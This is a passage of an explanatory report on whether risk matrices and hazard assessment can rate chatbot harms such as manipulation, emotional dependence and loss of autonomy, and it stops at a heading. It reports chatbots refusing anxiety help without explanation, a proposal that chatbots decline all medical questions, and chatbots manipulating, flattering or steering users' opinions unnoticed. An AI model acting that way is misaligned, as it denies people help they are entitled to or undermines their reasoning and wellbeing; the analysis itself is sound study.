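# Measuring psychological and social harms from AI systems with hazard-style risk assessment

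## What do hazard-style risk assessment and psychological harm mean?

Safety engineers use hazard-style risk assessment to decide which dangers of a product need attention first. They list what could go wrong, rate each item by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and start with the items that have the worst ratings. The method developed around aircraft, weapons and nuclear plants. Companies, standards bodies and lawmakers now also apply it to chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where the harms include manipulation, emotional dependence and loss of autonomy. Whether the method can assess such harms depends partly on how it works and partly on what these terms mean.

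### The steps of a hazard assessment

The International Organization for Standardization's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) defines the basic terms. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with its severity.

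A manufacturer assessing the risks of an electric heating pad for back pain begins by identifying hazards. The pad's heat is a hazard, a patient asleep on a pad with a jammed thermostat is in a hazardous situation, and the harm is a burn. The manufacturer then analyzes the risk by estimating how severe the burn would be and how probable it is. The medical-device consultant Agarwal (2021) warns in *Avoiding ISO 14971 Mistakes* that the word "burn" is too loose, since a burn can be superficial or life-threatening. The manufacturer has to specify which one it is rating.

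The manufacturer then evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with a limit it set beforehand. ISO requires objective criteria for this but does not set the acceptable level of risk. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer controls it. The best control is a pad that cannot get hot enough to burn anyone, followed in order by a cut-off switch, a warning light, and a line in the instruction leaflet. Finally, the manufacturer monitors the pad after sale. If complaints show more burns than it expected, it rates the hazard again.

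Many assessors do the rating on a risk matrix, a grid that turns one severity category and one likelihood category into a single risk level. A well-known example is in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard MIL-STD-882E, of which the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the current revision. The 2012 grid looks like this:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
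|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Each category has a written description: death is catastrophic, a permanent partial disability is critical, an injury that causes at least one missed day of work is marginal, and an injury that causes none is negligible. Suppose the heating pad causes a marginal injury, a burn that keeps a patient off work for two days. If the manufacturer expects this several times in the life of a pad, the likelihood is "probable" and the matrix gives a rating of "Serious". A cut-off switch that reduces the likelihood to "occasional" lowers the rating to "Medium". A much better switch that makes the burn "improbable" still gives "Medium", which is one sign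 that the matrix has mathematical faults even for physical hazards.

Likelihood also needs a unit. The Department of Defense describes each likelihood level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet, because an event that is unlikely in the life of one item can be expected in a fleet of thousands. For a chatbot, the unit might be a conversation, a user or a year of use. The choice matters because an event that occurs in one in a million conversations would happen about a hundred times a day if the chatbot had a hundred million conversations daily.

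### What the standards count as harm

The method comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, not of its separate parts. It spread through nuclear power, aviation and similar industries from the 1950s to the 1980s, according to *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025). The US military standard *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already has separate sections on hazard severity and hazard probability.

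For most of that history, harm meant physical harm to people and property, and later to the environment. Fearnley and colleagues, who want safety engineers to count psychological harm in its own right, think this focus was reasonable for its time. Everyone agrees that a crushed hand is bad, inspectors can see and count such injuries, and the machines of the period could do little other damage. Engineers did study mental strain, but mainly as a cause of accidents, such as when a crowded cockpit display overloads a pilot, who then reacts late.

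The Department of Defense still uses such a list, covering unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. A technician's work-related depression might count as an occupational illness, but a teenager's dependence on a chatbot does not obviously fit any of these categories.

ISO's current definition of harm is wider. It covers "injury or damage to the health of people" as well as damage to property and the environment. It does not name mental health but could include it. The previous edition of ISO 14971 referred to physical injury, and the 2019 edition dropped the word "physical". According to Medical Device HQ's *What is new in ISO 14971:2019*, manufacturers should now consider harms such as the stress of receiving a wrong diagnosis. Medical Device HQ is a training company, and its instructor Peter Sebelius sits on the standard's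 working group. Agarwal also reads the change as removing the limit to physical injury, though his example is the loss of personal data. ISO confirmed the 2019 edition in March 2025, so this wording is still in force.

But most chatbots fall outside the standard, because software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A company that sells a companion chatbot can say it has no such intention. ISO allows makers of other products to use the process but doesn't require them to.

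### The harms at issue

Psychological harm is emotional or mental suffering, or impaired mental functioning, ranging from passing distress to illness. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) provides many of the available cases. It surveyed 283 people in the summer of 2024, nearly all recruited by screening for US adults who had lived experience of mental health problems and had already had a bad psychological experience with a chatbot. One participant asked for help with social anxiety, got suggestions they couldn't carry out, and felt existential dread for a week. Another asked about obsessive-compulsive disorder and came away feeling guilty and alone. The paper defines psychological harm as any negative impact on mental or emotional well-being, which includes both a moment of irritation and a relapse. Anyone counting harms therefore has to decide how severe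 an effect must be to count.

Social harm is damage to a person's relationships or to the relations and institutions that people share. One survey participant said chatbot use had strained relations with family members, who came to see the participant as weak-willed or too emotional.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which honest argument leads someone to a belief that they authentically endorse. A companion chatbot, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, would be manipulating a lonely user if it reproached them every time they said goodbye. The report also describes a less obvious kind of influence, in an experiment where people wrote about social media with a biased AI assistant. Their own opinions moved towards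 the assistant's suggestions, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the bias.

Researchers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. One survey participant asked a chatbot about noises they had heard at home. The chatbot suggested a link to the participant's past schizophrenia, and the participant began to distrust their own senses. Chandra and colleagues classify this as manipulation and psychological control. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal, but the chatbot's goal in this case is hard to identify.

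Many ethicists hold that manipulation is wrong even if it has no bad consequences, because the manipulated person is not in control of their behaviour. This is a process harm, a wrong in how someone influences another person. If the victim then sends money to a fraudster, the financial loss is an outcome harm.

Emotional dependence is a felt need for a chatbot strong enough to cause distress or displace other parts of life. Fondness is not enough, and attachment may not be either. One participant told Chandra and colleagues that the chatbot felt like "the only way I was being heard". Another described a false sense of friendship that made it easier to withdraw from personal development. The second case is closer to dependence because the chatbot had begun to displace another part of the person's life. Bengio and colleagues describe dependence in more clinical terms, citing craving, an unhealthy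 pattern of submission and self-deception.

Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices using their own reasoning and values. Bengio and colleagues divide it into authenticity (having values and motives that are really one's own) and agency (having the freedom and means to act on them). In their account, both depend on competence, the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself. The people whose opinions drifted with the writing assistant lost some authenticity. A survey participant who relied on a chatbot for ideas and feared that their critical thinking had declined was worried about competence.

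An assessor also has to record who bears the harm. The week of dread affected only the user, but family friction also affects relatives, who may never have opened the app. ISO already recognizes this for devices, noting that risks can involve injury to the patient, the user and "other persons". Harm to society is much harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues suggest that manipulative content could erode public trust in information, and that people with weaker decision-making skills could become worse at overseeing AI. They say it is highly speculative that damage to individuals adds up to wider social disruption, and that researchers lack methods to detect it.

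Researchers also classify these harms differently. Chandra and colleagues describe friction in relationships and social withdrawal as societal consequences. An earlier scheme by Shelby and others, as summarised by Fearnley and colleagues, separates harm between people from harm to society. It counts loss of agency as harm between people, whereas Chandra and colleagues count it as harm to identity. Totals from the two schemes would therefore not be comparable.

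### Why the same reply can help one user and hurt another

Chandra and colleagues sorted the contents of 290 usable scenarios from their survey into three lists. The first has 19 AI behaviours, such as giving harmful suggestions, flattering the user or refusing to help. The second has 21 psychological impacts, among them over-reliance, distress and social withdrawal. The third has 15 user contexts, including a person's history, current state of mind and reason for turning to the chatbot. Seven people with lived experience of mental health problems, all from an advisory board on technology design, then checked the lists and discussed remedies in three one-hour workshops.

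The lists translate fairly well into the language of hazard assessment. The behaviour is the hazard, a particular user's encounter with it is the hazardous situation, and the impact is the harm. Agarwal describes the links between these elements in medical devices as many-to-many, so one situation can lead to several harms and several situations can lead to the same harm. Chandra and colleagues found the same pattern in chatbots and illustrated it with composite characters built from the survey answers. John and Leah both receive a harmful suggestion at a sensitive moment. The chatbot tells John, who is restless but coping, to express his anger directly, and he starts to doubt the chatbot. It tells Leah, who struggles with her body image, to "regain discipline", and she comes to physical harm. Two other characters, Jane and Raj, feel that the chatbot has erased their individuality, Jane because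 it refuses to help her and Raj because it talks him out of his sense of reality.

John and Leah suffer different harms, and neither benefits. The survey was unlikely to show a benefit, since the researchers sought out people whom a chatbot had hurt. Still, their material suggests that a refusal could plausibly protect one person from a dangerous answer and leave another feeling abandoned. One workshop member wanted chatbots to decline all medical questions, to protect users from bad advice. But when one survey participant asked for ways to reduce anxiety, the chatbot refused without properly explaining why or acknowledging the problem, and the participant became more anxious. Advice about discipline probably also affects people differently, and might help an amateur runner.

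An assessor therefore has to rate severity for each combination of behaviour and user, rather than give a behaviour such as "refuses to answer" a single rating. Makers of medical devices face the same problem and handle it by specifying the intended patients and conditions of use. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary, and often does not know who is typing or what state they are in.

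Although the survey is good evidence of what can happen, it is poor evidence of how often it happens. About half of the scenarios involved interference with daily activities, and the effects lasted a year or more in 7.6%, but these figures come only from people the researchers selected for having had a bad experience. More than three quarters of participants were 35 or younger, and most scenarios involved ChatGPT. Participants also judged for themselves that the chatbot was the cause.

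### Reliability and construct validity

Any rating of severity or likelihood rests on some measurement, which psychologists judge by its reliability and construct validity. A reliable measurement is consistent, so the same person in the same condition should get about the same score next week, and two raters should agree about the same case. This is difficult even for bodily injuries. Agarwal reports that medical experts apply words such as "minor" and "critical" inconsistently. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is named for. A questionnaire on emotional dependence that mostly asked about hours of use could be reliable but measure only heavy use, so a novelist who drafts dialogue with a chatbot all day would be rated as dependent. Tests of AI systems have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues note that models can reach the right answers on multiple-choice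 tests by shortcuts, which inflates their scores for the ability being tested. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, so they lack a fixed meaning against which to check a measure of it.

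## What does a risk matrix get wrong even for physical hazards?

The Department of Defense's matrix did not reflect the heating pad's better switch, and other risk matrices have faults too. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices lose information about the size of risks and can rank them in the wrong order. Cox measures the size of a risk in the usual way, as likelihood multiplied by severity. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of spilling 100 litres of fuel is as large a risk as a certain spill of ten litres.

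### Ties and reversals

Even the smallest possible risk matrix, a two-by-two grid, has these faults. Suppose likelihood and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at 0.5. A hazard is rated "low" if both scores are low, "high" if both are high, and "medium" if one is low and the other high. Likelihood times severity then ranges from 0 to 0.25 in the low cell, from 0 to 0.5 in the two medium cells, and from 0.25 to 1 in the high cell.

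Because these ranges overlap, the ratings guarantee the right order only when one hazard is rated low and the other high. If hazards are evenly spread over the grid, one random pair in eight meets that condition. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs. Some of the other pairs are ties, and many come out in the right order, but the user can't tell which ones are right.

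A risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls "range compression." Reversals, where the smaller risk gets the higher rating, are worse. In the small matrix, a hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.45 each has a product of about 0.20 and a low rating. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.51 has a medium rating, though its product is about 0.026, roughly an eighth as large.

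*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's that uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier version of the US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent". Each one-ounce leak is negligible, so the first machine's risk is rated "Medium", while the ten-pound leak is marginal or critical and is rated "High". But the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

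The example assumes that the harm depends on the total amount of fuel spilled. If the ground can absorb an ounce at a time but not ten pounds at once, the matrix may have ranked the spills correctly. An assessor can't tell from the ratings whether it did, because the matrix rates the severity of a single spill and doesn't add the spills up.

### When the serious hazards are the rare ones

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Suppose that in the small matrix every hazard's likelihood equals 0.75 minus its severity. Five such hazards look like this:

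| Severity | Likelihood | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The product of severity and likelihood is largest where the two are equal and falls off on both sides. It is 0.125 at severities of 0.25 and 0.5, where hazards enter and leave the low cell. Every hazard rated low therefore has a product of at least 0.125, which is more than any hazard rated medium has. No hazard is rated high, since two numbers above 0.5 can't add up to 0.75.

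Whenever two of these hazards have different ratings, the matrix ranks them backwards. If severities are evenly spread between 0 and 0.75 and the user tosses a coin to rank hazards with the same rating, only 28% of all pairs end up in the right order on average, compared with 50% if the user tossed a coin for every pair. Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless".

A negative correlation between likelihood and severity can make a matrix rank hazards in the wrong order, but whether it does also depends on where the hazards fall. If likelihood equals 1.25 minus severity, the correlation is just as negative, but the hazards with larger products of likelihood and severity fall in the high cell and those with smaller products fall in the medium cells, so the matrix correctly orders every pair with different ratings.

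In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in real data. They used Canadian frequency estimates from 1987 to 1996 to place twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit in a matrix based on British health-service categories. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. They expect negative correlations to be common, because safety work concentrates on the most serious hazards and makes them rare.

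These data clearly showed range compression, with products in the "low" category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. But the real infections showed no reversal between low and medium. The researchers found a reversal only after they generated four extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these had products of 0.21 and 0.5 and were rated medium, while a real virus with a product of 3 was rated low. The researchers concluded that the fault is real but had limited practical scope in this case. The test was weak, because few of the real infections were rated above low and the researchers set the severity values, round numbers from 10 to 100,000, by judgement.

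### Cox's conditions for a sound colouring

Cox also worked out which colourings avoid the worst errors, with green as the lowest rating and red as the highest. "Weak consistency" requires every hazard in a red cell to be a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. "Betweenness" requires that a hazard that gradually becomes more likely and more severe does not jump straight from green to red. "Consistent colouring" requires equal risks to have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because points of equal risk lie on a curve and the edges of the cells are straight. For example, a likelihood of 0.8 with a severity of 0.3 is the same risk as 0.6 with 0.4 or 0.4 with 0.6. Cox therefore applies this condition only to the red and green cells.

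The conditions rule out a surprising number of designs. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, goes through the proofs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because the curves of equal risk slope across the shared edge and leave some green hazards above some red ones. Nor can there be a red cell in the lowest row or column, where products go down to zero. With three colours and evenly divided scales, only one 3×3 matrix is left:

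| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

Here the green products go no higher than 0.33 and the red ones start at 0.44, so red and green never overlap. Yellow overlaps with both, so even the best possible colouring rates some smaller risks above larger ones. For example, a hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.35 each is yellow with a product of 0.12, while one with a likelihood of 0.3 and a severity of 0.95 is green with a product of 0.29.

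Few safety engineers would accept this grid, since it gives a green rating to a nearly maximal harm with a likelihood of 0.3. The Department of Defense rates even an "improbable" catastrophe as "Medium", possibly because people want to avoid catastrophes more strongly than the product of likelihood and severity implies. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk rating has to include how the decision-maker feels about each outcome, which likelihood and severity alone leave out. On this view, colours and scores are an attempt to include those feelings, but they are meaningless if someone other than the decision-maker chose them.

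Risk matrices are often coloured inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. The Society of Petroleum Engineers published a summary of a review in which most of the papers examined had this flaw.

### Why assessors can't multiply the ranks

Many organisations number the categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers to get a risk score. But the categories form an ordinal scale, which ranks them without measuring the distances between them, just as finishing places in a race don't show how far apart the runners were. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, on which "twice as much" has a meaning. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, criticises guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority on this ground, because its scores make a remote but hazardous event look twice as risky as an improbable major one.

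Because only the order of the categories is meaningful, all sets of numbers that keep that order are equally valid. Krisper lists several. The table below applies four of them to a rare catastrophe (highest of five severity levels, lowest likelihood) and a recurring nuisance (second-lowest severity, middle likelihood).

| Numbers for the five levels, lowest to highest | Rare catastrophe | Recurring nuisance | Larger risk |
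|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Nuisance |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | Nuisance |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Catastrophe |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (smallest score is worst) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Catastrophe |

The two hazards are the same in every row. The second row also gives the catastrophe a risk of zero, because a zero on either scale makes their product zero. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example from Bratvold, a critic of matrices. With ascending scores, "severe losses" took priority over preventing a blowout, and reversing the scale changed the order.

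Adding the ranks is no more valid in general than multiplying them, and weighting them adds another arbitrary choice. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix that gives severity a weight of 0.6 and likelihood 0.4, with no reason given. Its cell scores match a weighted sum. An almost certain but negligible event scores 2.6, just below the 2.8 for a catastrophe that almost never happens. With equal weights, the scores would be 3.0 and 2.5, reversing the order.

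### How people fill in and read matrices

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows the true likelihood and severity. In practice they have to choose a category, and Cox argues that nobody can do this objectively when the consequences are uncertain. A slip on a wet kitchen floor usually causes a bruise and occasionally a death. One assessor might rate the bruise and another the death, so they could reach opposite ratings while agreeing on all the facts.

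The category descriptions are often ambiguous too. Krisper includes this in a list of 24 problems with matrices and gives the example of ISO 26262, a standard for car electronics, in which engineers rate how often drivers meet a dangerous situation. One level is "a few times a year for the great majority of drivers" and the next is "once a month or more often for an average driver". It is unclear which level fits a situation that arises eight times a year, or how large a "great majority" is. Engineers can also rate a situation by its share of driving time instead of the number of occasions, which may give a different level. According to Krisper, a borderline change that lowers the final safety class from D to C halves the development effort, so a company has a financial reason to prefer the lower rating.

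Krisper describes two more problems, which arise after an assessor has chosen a rating. The matrix doesn't record uncertainty, because an assessor who is nearly sure of a rating and one who is guessing put the same mark in the same cell. Years can also pass before an accident shows whether a rating was right, and by then the people who made it may have left. Krisper acknowledges that late feedback also affects fully numerical methods.

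Clearer category names might help, but they are unlikely to remove disagreements that come from assessors' worldviews and beliefs. To help designers choose suitable names, Jensen and Hansen asked students of engineering or occupational safety to rate 16 words or phrases for each of severity, likelihood and exposure on a 100-point scale, and analysed 84 completed surveys. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave vastly different ratings to the same hazard, and the scatter remained high even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced it to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state.

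The experimental evidence is better on how people read a finished matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with UK adults, using invented flood risks. In the first, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrix designs, then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. The average score was 7.60 with a standard matrix and 7.21 with text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People shown a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner did slightly better than those shown text, averaging 7.75.

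The second experiment, with 1,273 people, tested the numbers on the axes. Each level stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one before, and the researchers told all participants this. Those who saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 scored 7.61 on average, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.39. The second group still scored higher when the researchers left out the questions whose answers people could read off the new labels. Many people seem to treat a step from 4 to 5 as small unless the label shows its size.

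The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the experiments, notes that the UK government used the growing-cell shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. Still, people with the better labels got more than 40% of the questions wrong. The participants were members of the public, most with little or no experience of matrices, so professionals may do better.

Colour may also distort decisions. *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports signs from two randomised studies that people prefer a safety measure that moves a hazard into a new colour, even when another would be at least as good. The effect was not consistent across levels of impact, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, a manufacturer might choose a switch that moves a hazard from a red cell to a yellow one over a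 switch that prevents more burns.

### What matrices are good for, and which faults remain

The main argument for risk matrices is that filling them in helps the assessors. Talbot (2017), who sells risk-assessment software, argues in *What's right with risk matrices?* that they start useful discussions, keep workshops on track and direct attention to the worst risks. In one example, a pipe is leaking in an office kitchen. The assessors first judge a slip to be "unlikely", then check the incident reports, find more than seven slips in ten years, and raise the rating to "possible". Having to pick a category made them check the reports, and the completed form records why they chose that rating.

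Nicholls and Carroll (2017), in *Is there value in a 'one size fits all' approach*, make a similar case from the chemical industry, where they work as risk consultants. Teams there check each part of a plant for what could go wrong, then use a matrix to pick the events that need closer study. Tied ratings matter little at either end of the scale, because the team must act on every intolerable risk and can leave the trivial ones alone. Talbot likewise thinks it makes little difference whether a risk is third or fourth on a list of ten if all ten need attention.

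This is a good defence of a rough first sort, provided the sort doesn't discard anything important. But Nicholls and Carroll describe how a team could send an event for detailed analysis because the matrix shows it as intolerable, and then find it broadly acceptable, while an event the team set aside is the larger risk. There is also little direct evidence that matrices improve decisions. Cox found little rigorous research on this in 2008, and Krisper still found hardly any in 2021.

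Careful design removes some of the faults. Talbot recommends stating each risk precisely and rating a minor injury, a major injury and a death from the same wet floor as separate risks. This keeps assessors from rating different outcomes as if they were the same risk, but the separate ratings can't then be combined. According to the international standard on risk-assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no number of low risks makes a medium one. A hazard split into enough parts could therefore receive only low ratings.

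A matrix can also define its levels as numerical bands on a logarithmic scale, where each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives examples of tenfold bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year and a severity between one and ten deaths or the equivalent in injuries. If both axes use tenfold bands, adding the ranks is a fair approximation of multiplying likelihood by severity, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. This is the one common case in which arithmetic on ranks is justified. Adding and multiplying ranks can give different priorities, contrary to Talbot's claim. With levels numbered 1 to 5, the rare catastrophe scores 6 and the nuisance 5 when the ranks are added, but the catastrophe scores 5 and the nuisance 6 when they are multiplied.

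Logarithmic bands also limit the reversals but do not eliminate them. The Ministry's example cell covers a hundredfold range, from one expected death in 100,000 years to one in 1,000 years. A hazard near the top of that cell can be almost ten times as large as one near the bottom of a cell one step higher. The ranges of cells two steps apart do not overlap, so their order is reliable.

Four problems remain: ties, reversals between neighbouring cells, missing uncertainty and disagreements between assessors. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix if it is used to "inform, but not drive" decisions, which seems reasonable for hazards such as fuel leaks and burns. But the logarithmic repair works only if assessors can count severity in a unit such as litres or deaths, and manipulation and emotional dependence probably have no such unit.

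## Do manipulation, dependence and loss of autonomy fit a severity and likelihood grid?

The lack of a unit for severity is only one obstacle. Rating a hazard by severity and likelihood makes sense if six conditions hold. The harm has to be an event that an assessor can count, and the count has to have a known denominator, such as users or hours of use. One severity scale has to cover all the harms on the list. The harm should be about as bad for one user as for another. It should be clear what would have happened without the product. Victims should notice the harm, so that they complain or see a doctor.

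The heating pad meets these conditions fairly well. A burn happens on a particular night, the manufacturer can count burns per pad per year, and doctors can grade them by depth. Most people's skin burns at about the same temperature. A patient without a pad would have no burn, and burns hurt, although a patient with nerve damage might not feel one. The three chatbot harms do much worse:

| Condition | Manipulation | Emotional dependence | Loss of autonomy |
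|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is a countable event | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails |
| Exposure has a known unit | Partly holds | Fails | Fails |
| One scale covers severity | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The harm is similar for every user | Holds only for the process harm | Fails | Fails |
| The baseline is clear | Holds only for the process harm | Fails | Fails |
| Victims notice the harm | Often fails | Partly holds | Fails |

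### Harm without an event

Unlike a burn, emotional dependence does not happen at an identifiable moment. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report from the think tank CFG, describes the harm as cumulative, with no single exchange or design feature responsible for it. It cites the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot made by Character.AI. According to legal filings, he began using the chatbot, came to depend on it and then withdrew from the people around him. Fearnley and colleagues note that the company denied his mother's allegations. Even if the filings are accurate, an assessor could not say on which day he became dependent or which message was to blame.

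Safety engineers already deal with slow physical harms. Noise damages hearing over years, and each dose of radiation adds a little to the risk of cancer. But engineers can measure decibels and doses, and they know roughly how much is too much. Companion chatbots have no agreed measure of dose. CFG argues that the obvious candidate, hours of use, is the kind of measure that has caused trouble in social media research. "Screen time" lumps together people of different ages and states of mind who see different content, and how they use a platform seems to matter more than how long they spend on it.

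Loss of autonomy is even less like an event. Someone who has relied on a chatbot to draft every difficult message for two years may have lost the ability to write one unaided, even though no single draft caused the loss.

Manipulation is easier to locate. If a companion chatbot tells a user that it will be miserable when they leave, the sentence appears in the log with a timestamp.

*Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, includes harms "accumulated over time" among those that can justify a ban. An assessor still has to decide how much accumulated harm counts as a case, and changing that threshold changes the number of cases.

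### One fact, three likelihoods

Imagine a companion app with 10 million users, each of whom has 200 conversations a year. Every year 10,000 users become severely dependent on it. The assessor uses the Department of Defense's matrix and rates severe dependence as "critical". Suppose the assessor also treats one in 200,000 as "improbable", one in 1,000 as "occasional" and near certainty as "frequent". The rating then depends on the unit:

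| Unit | Likelihood of severe dependence | Category | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 200,000 | Improbable | Medium |
| One user in a year | 1 in 1,000 | Occasional | Serious |
| The whole product in a year | Nearly certain | Frequent | High |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a company can get a low rating by using conversations as the unit, and a critic can get a high one by using the whole product.

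Dependence builds on earlier conversations, so the hundredth may well carry more risk than the first. The likelihood per conversation is therefore the least informative figure, because it assigns every conversation the same small chance of causing dependence.

The per-user figure is better because users are the ones who can be harmed. It would also let a regulator compare an app that has many short conversations with one that has a few long ones. But it can still mislead if the risk is concentrated in a small group. If all 10,000 cases come from the 500,000 heaviest users, the risk is one in 50 for them and zero for the other 9.5 million.

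The count also depends on the period chosen, because the 10,000 are new cases each year. If dependence lasts three years on average, about 30,000 people will be dependent at any one time once the total levels off. A survey could therefore correctly find 30,000 dependent people while a company correctly reports 10,000 new cases a year.

### Two million mild cases

Now suppose the same app leaves 2 million users slightly less confident about making decisions on their own. That is one user in five, so the likelihood is "frequent", but the severity is "negligible" and the rating is "Medium". Severe dependence, counted per user, is rated "Serious". A company that addresses hazards in order of their ratings would deal with dependence first.

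To compare the totals, the assessor has to weight each case by its severity. Suppose a severe case counts for 0.2 and a mild one for 0.002, on a scale where 0 is no harm. The dependence then totals 2,000 (10,000 × 0.2), and the loss of confidence totals 4,000 (2 million × 0.002). The larger harm ranks lower in the matrix because, as with Cox's fuel leaks, the ranking doesn't add up the cases.

Fuel is measured in litres, but these weights are invented. They make a severe case 100 times as bad as a mild one. If the ratio were 200, the totals would be equal, and if it were 300, dependence would be the larger harm. Probably no one could establish the ratio that precisely.

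Some people would also object to adding up harms across people, because they think no number of slightly less confident people can outweigh one person whose life has fallen apart. On that view, the matrix ranks the two harms correctly, though by luck. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* are closer to this view. They tell authorities to consider how many people a harm affects, but also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. By contrast, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, argue that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society. Partly for this reason, they designed their experiments at Google DeepMind to look for small effects.

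Weights are even harder to set when the harms differ in kind. A nervous user who hands every decision to a chatbot may feel much calmer, but they have also lost autonomy. Scoring this in a single severity column requires deciding whether the user is better or worse off overall. That depends on what makes a life go well, a question on which safety engineers have no special expertise.

### Different users and missing baselines

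The same reply can affect two users very differently, as with John and Leah. CFG describes vulnerability as a gradient that includes every user. Youth and mental illness move people along it, and isolation, a crisis or a major life change can too.

Makers of physical products can identify a vulnerable group and design for it, as toymakers do with small children. Lonely users are harder to identify because loneliness comes and goes, and people don't report it when they register. Companion apps also attract lonely people, so the most exposed users may also be the most vulnerable.

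Averages can hide these users. If the 10,000 severely dependent users each lose 20 points on a 100-point scale of well-being, the average for all 10 million falls by 0.02 points, which no ordinary survey would detect. CFG goes further, calling a small average effect a "mathematical inevitability" when researchers pool such different people and kinds of use, whether or not serious harm is occurring. This is a fair warning about severe harms that are rare, but "inevitability" is too strong, because a severe harm to a third of users would clearly show up in the average.

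The assessor also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the app. Of the 10,000 dependent users, perhaps 4,000 would have become just as dependent on gaming or alcohol, so the app would have added only 6,000 cases. Other users might have been lonelier without it. The company can't observe this baseline, and comparing users with non-users doesn't help much if lonely people are more likely to sign up.

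*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) describes the same difficulty for AI in general. Exact causes and effects are hard to trace because the causes of harm can lie anywhere from the collection of training data to the way people use a system and the society around them. The European Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee that someone will become depressed because of other events in their life. This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but an assessor still has to decide how much of the depression to attribute to the AI system.

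Researchers could get a baseline by randomly giving some people access to an app and not others, but they can't ethically set out to make people severely dependent. Akbulut and colleagues kept the potential harm in their experiments low because they thought inducing real harm would be indefensible.

The right baseline for autonomy is unclear even in theory, because nobody forms opinions alone. Without a chatbot, a voter would have asked a friend, read a newspaper or searched the web, any of which would also have influenced them.

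Loss of skill is somewhat easier to measure, since researchers can compare people who learned with and without help. CFG cites a study of software developers learning a new programming language. Those who had AI generate solutions or fix their code ended up understanding the concepts less well than those who asked it for explanations. Whether this harmed the first group depends on whether they needed the skill, since most people who own a calculator don't regret being slower at long division.

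### Harm that users don't notice

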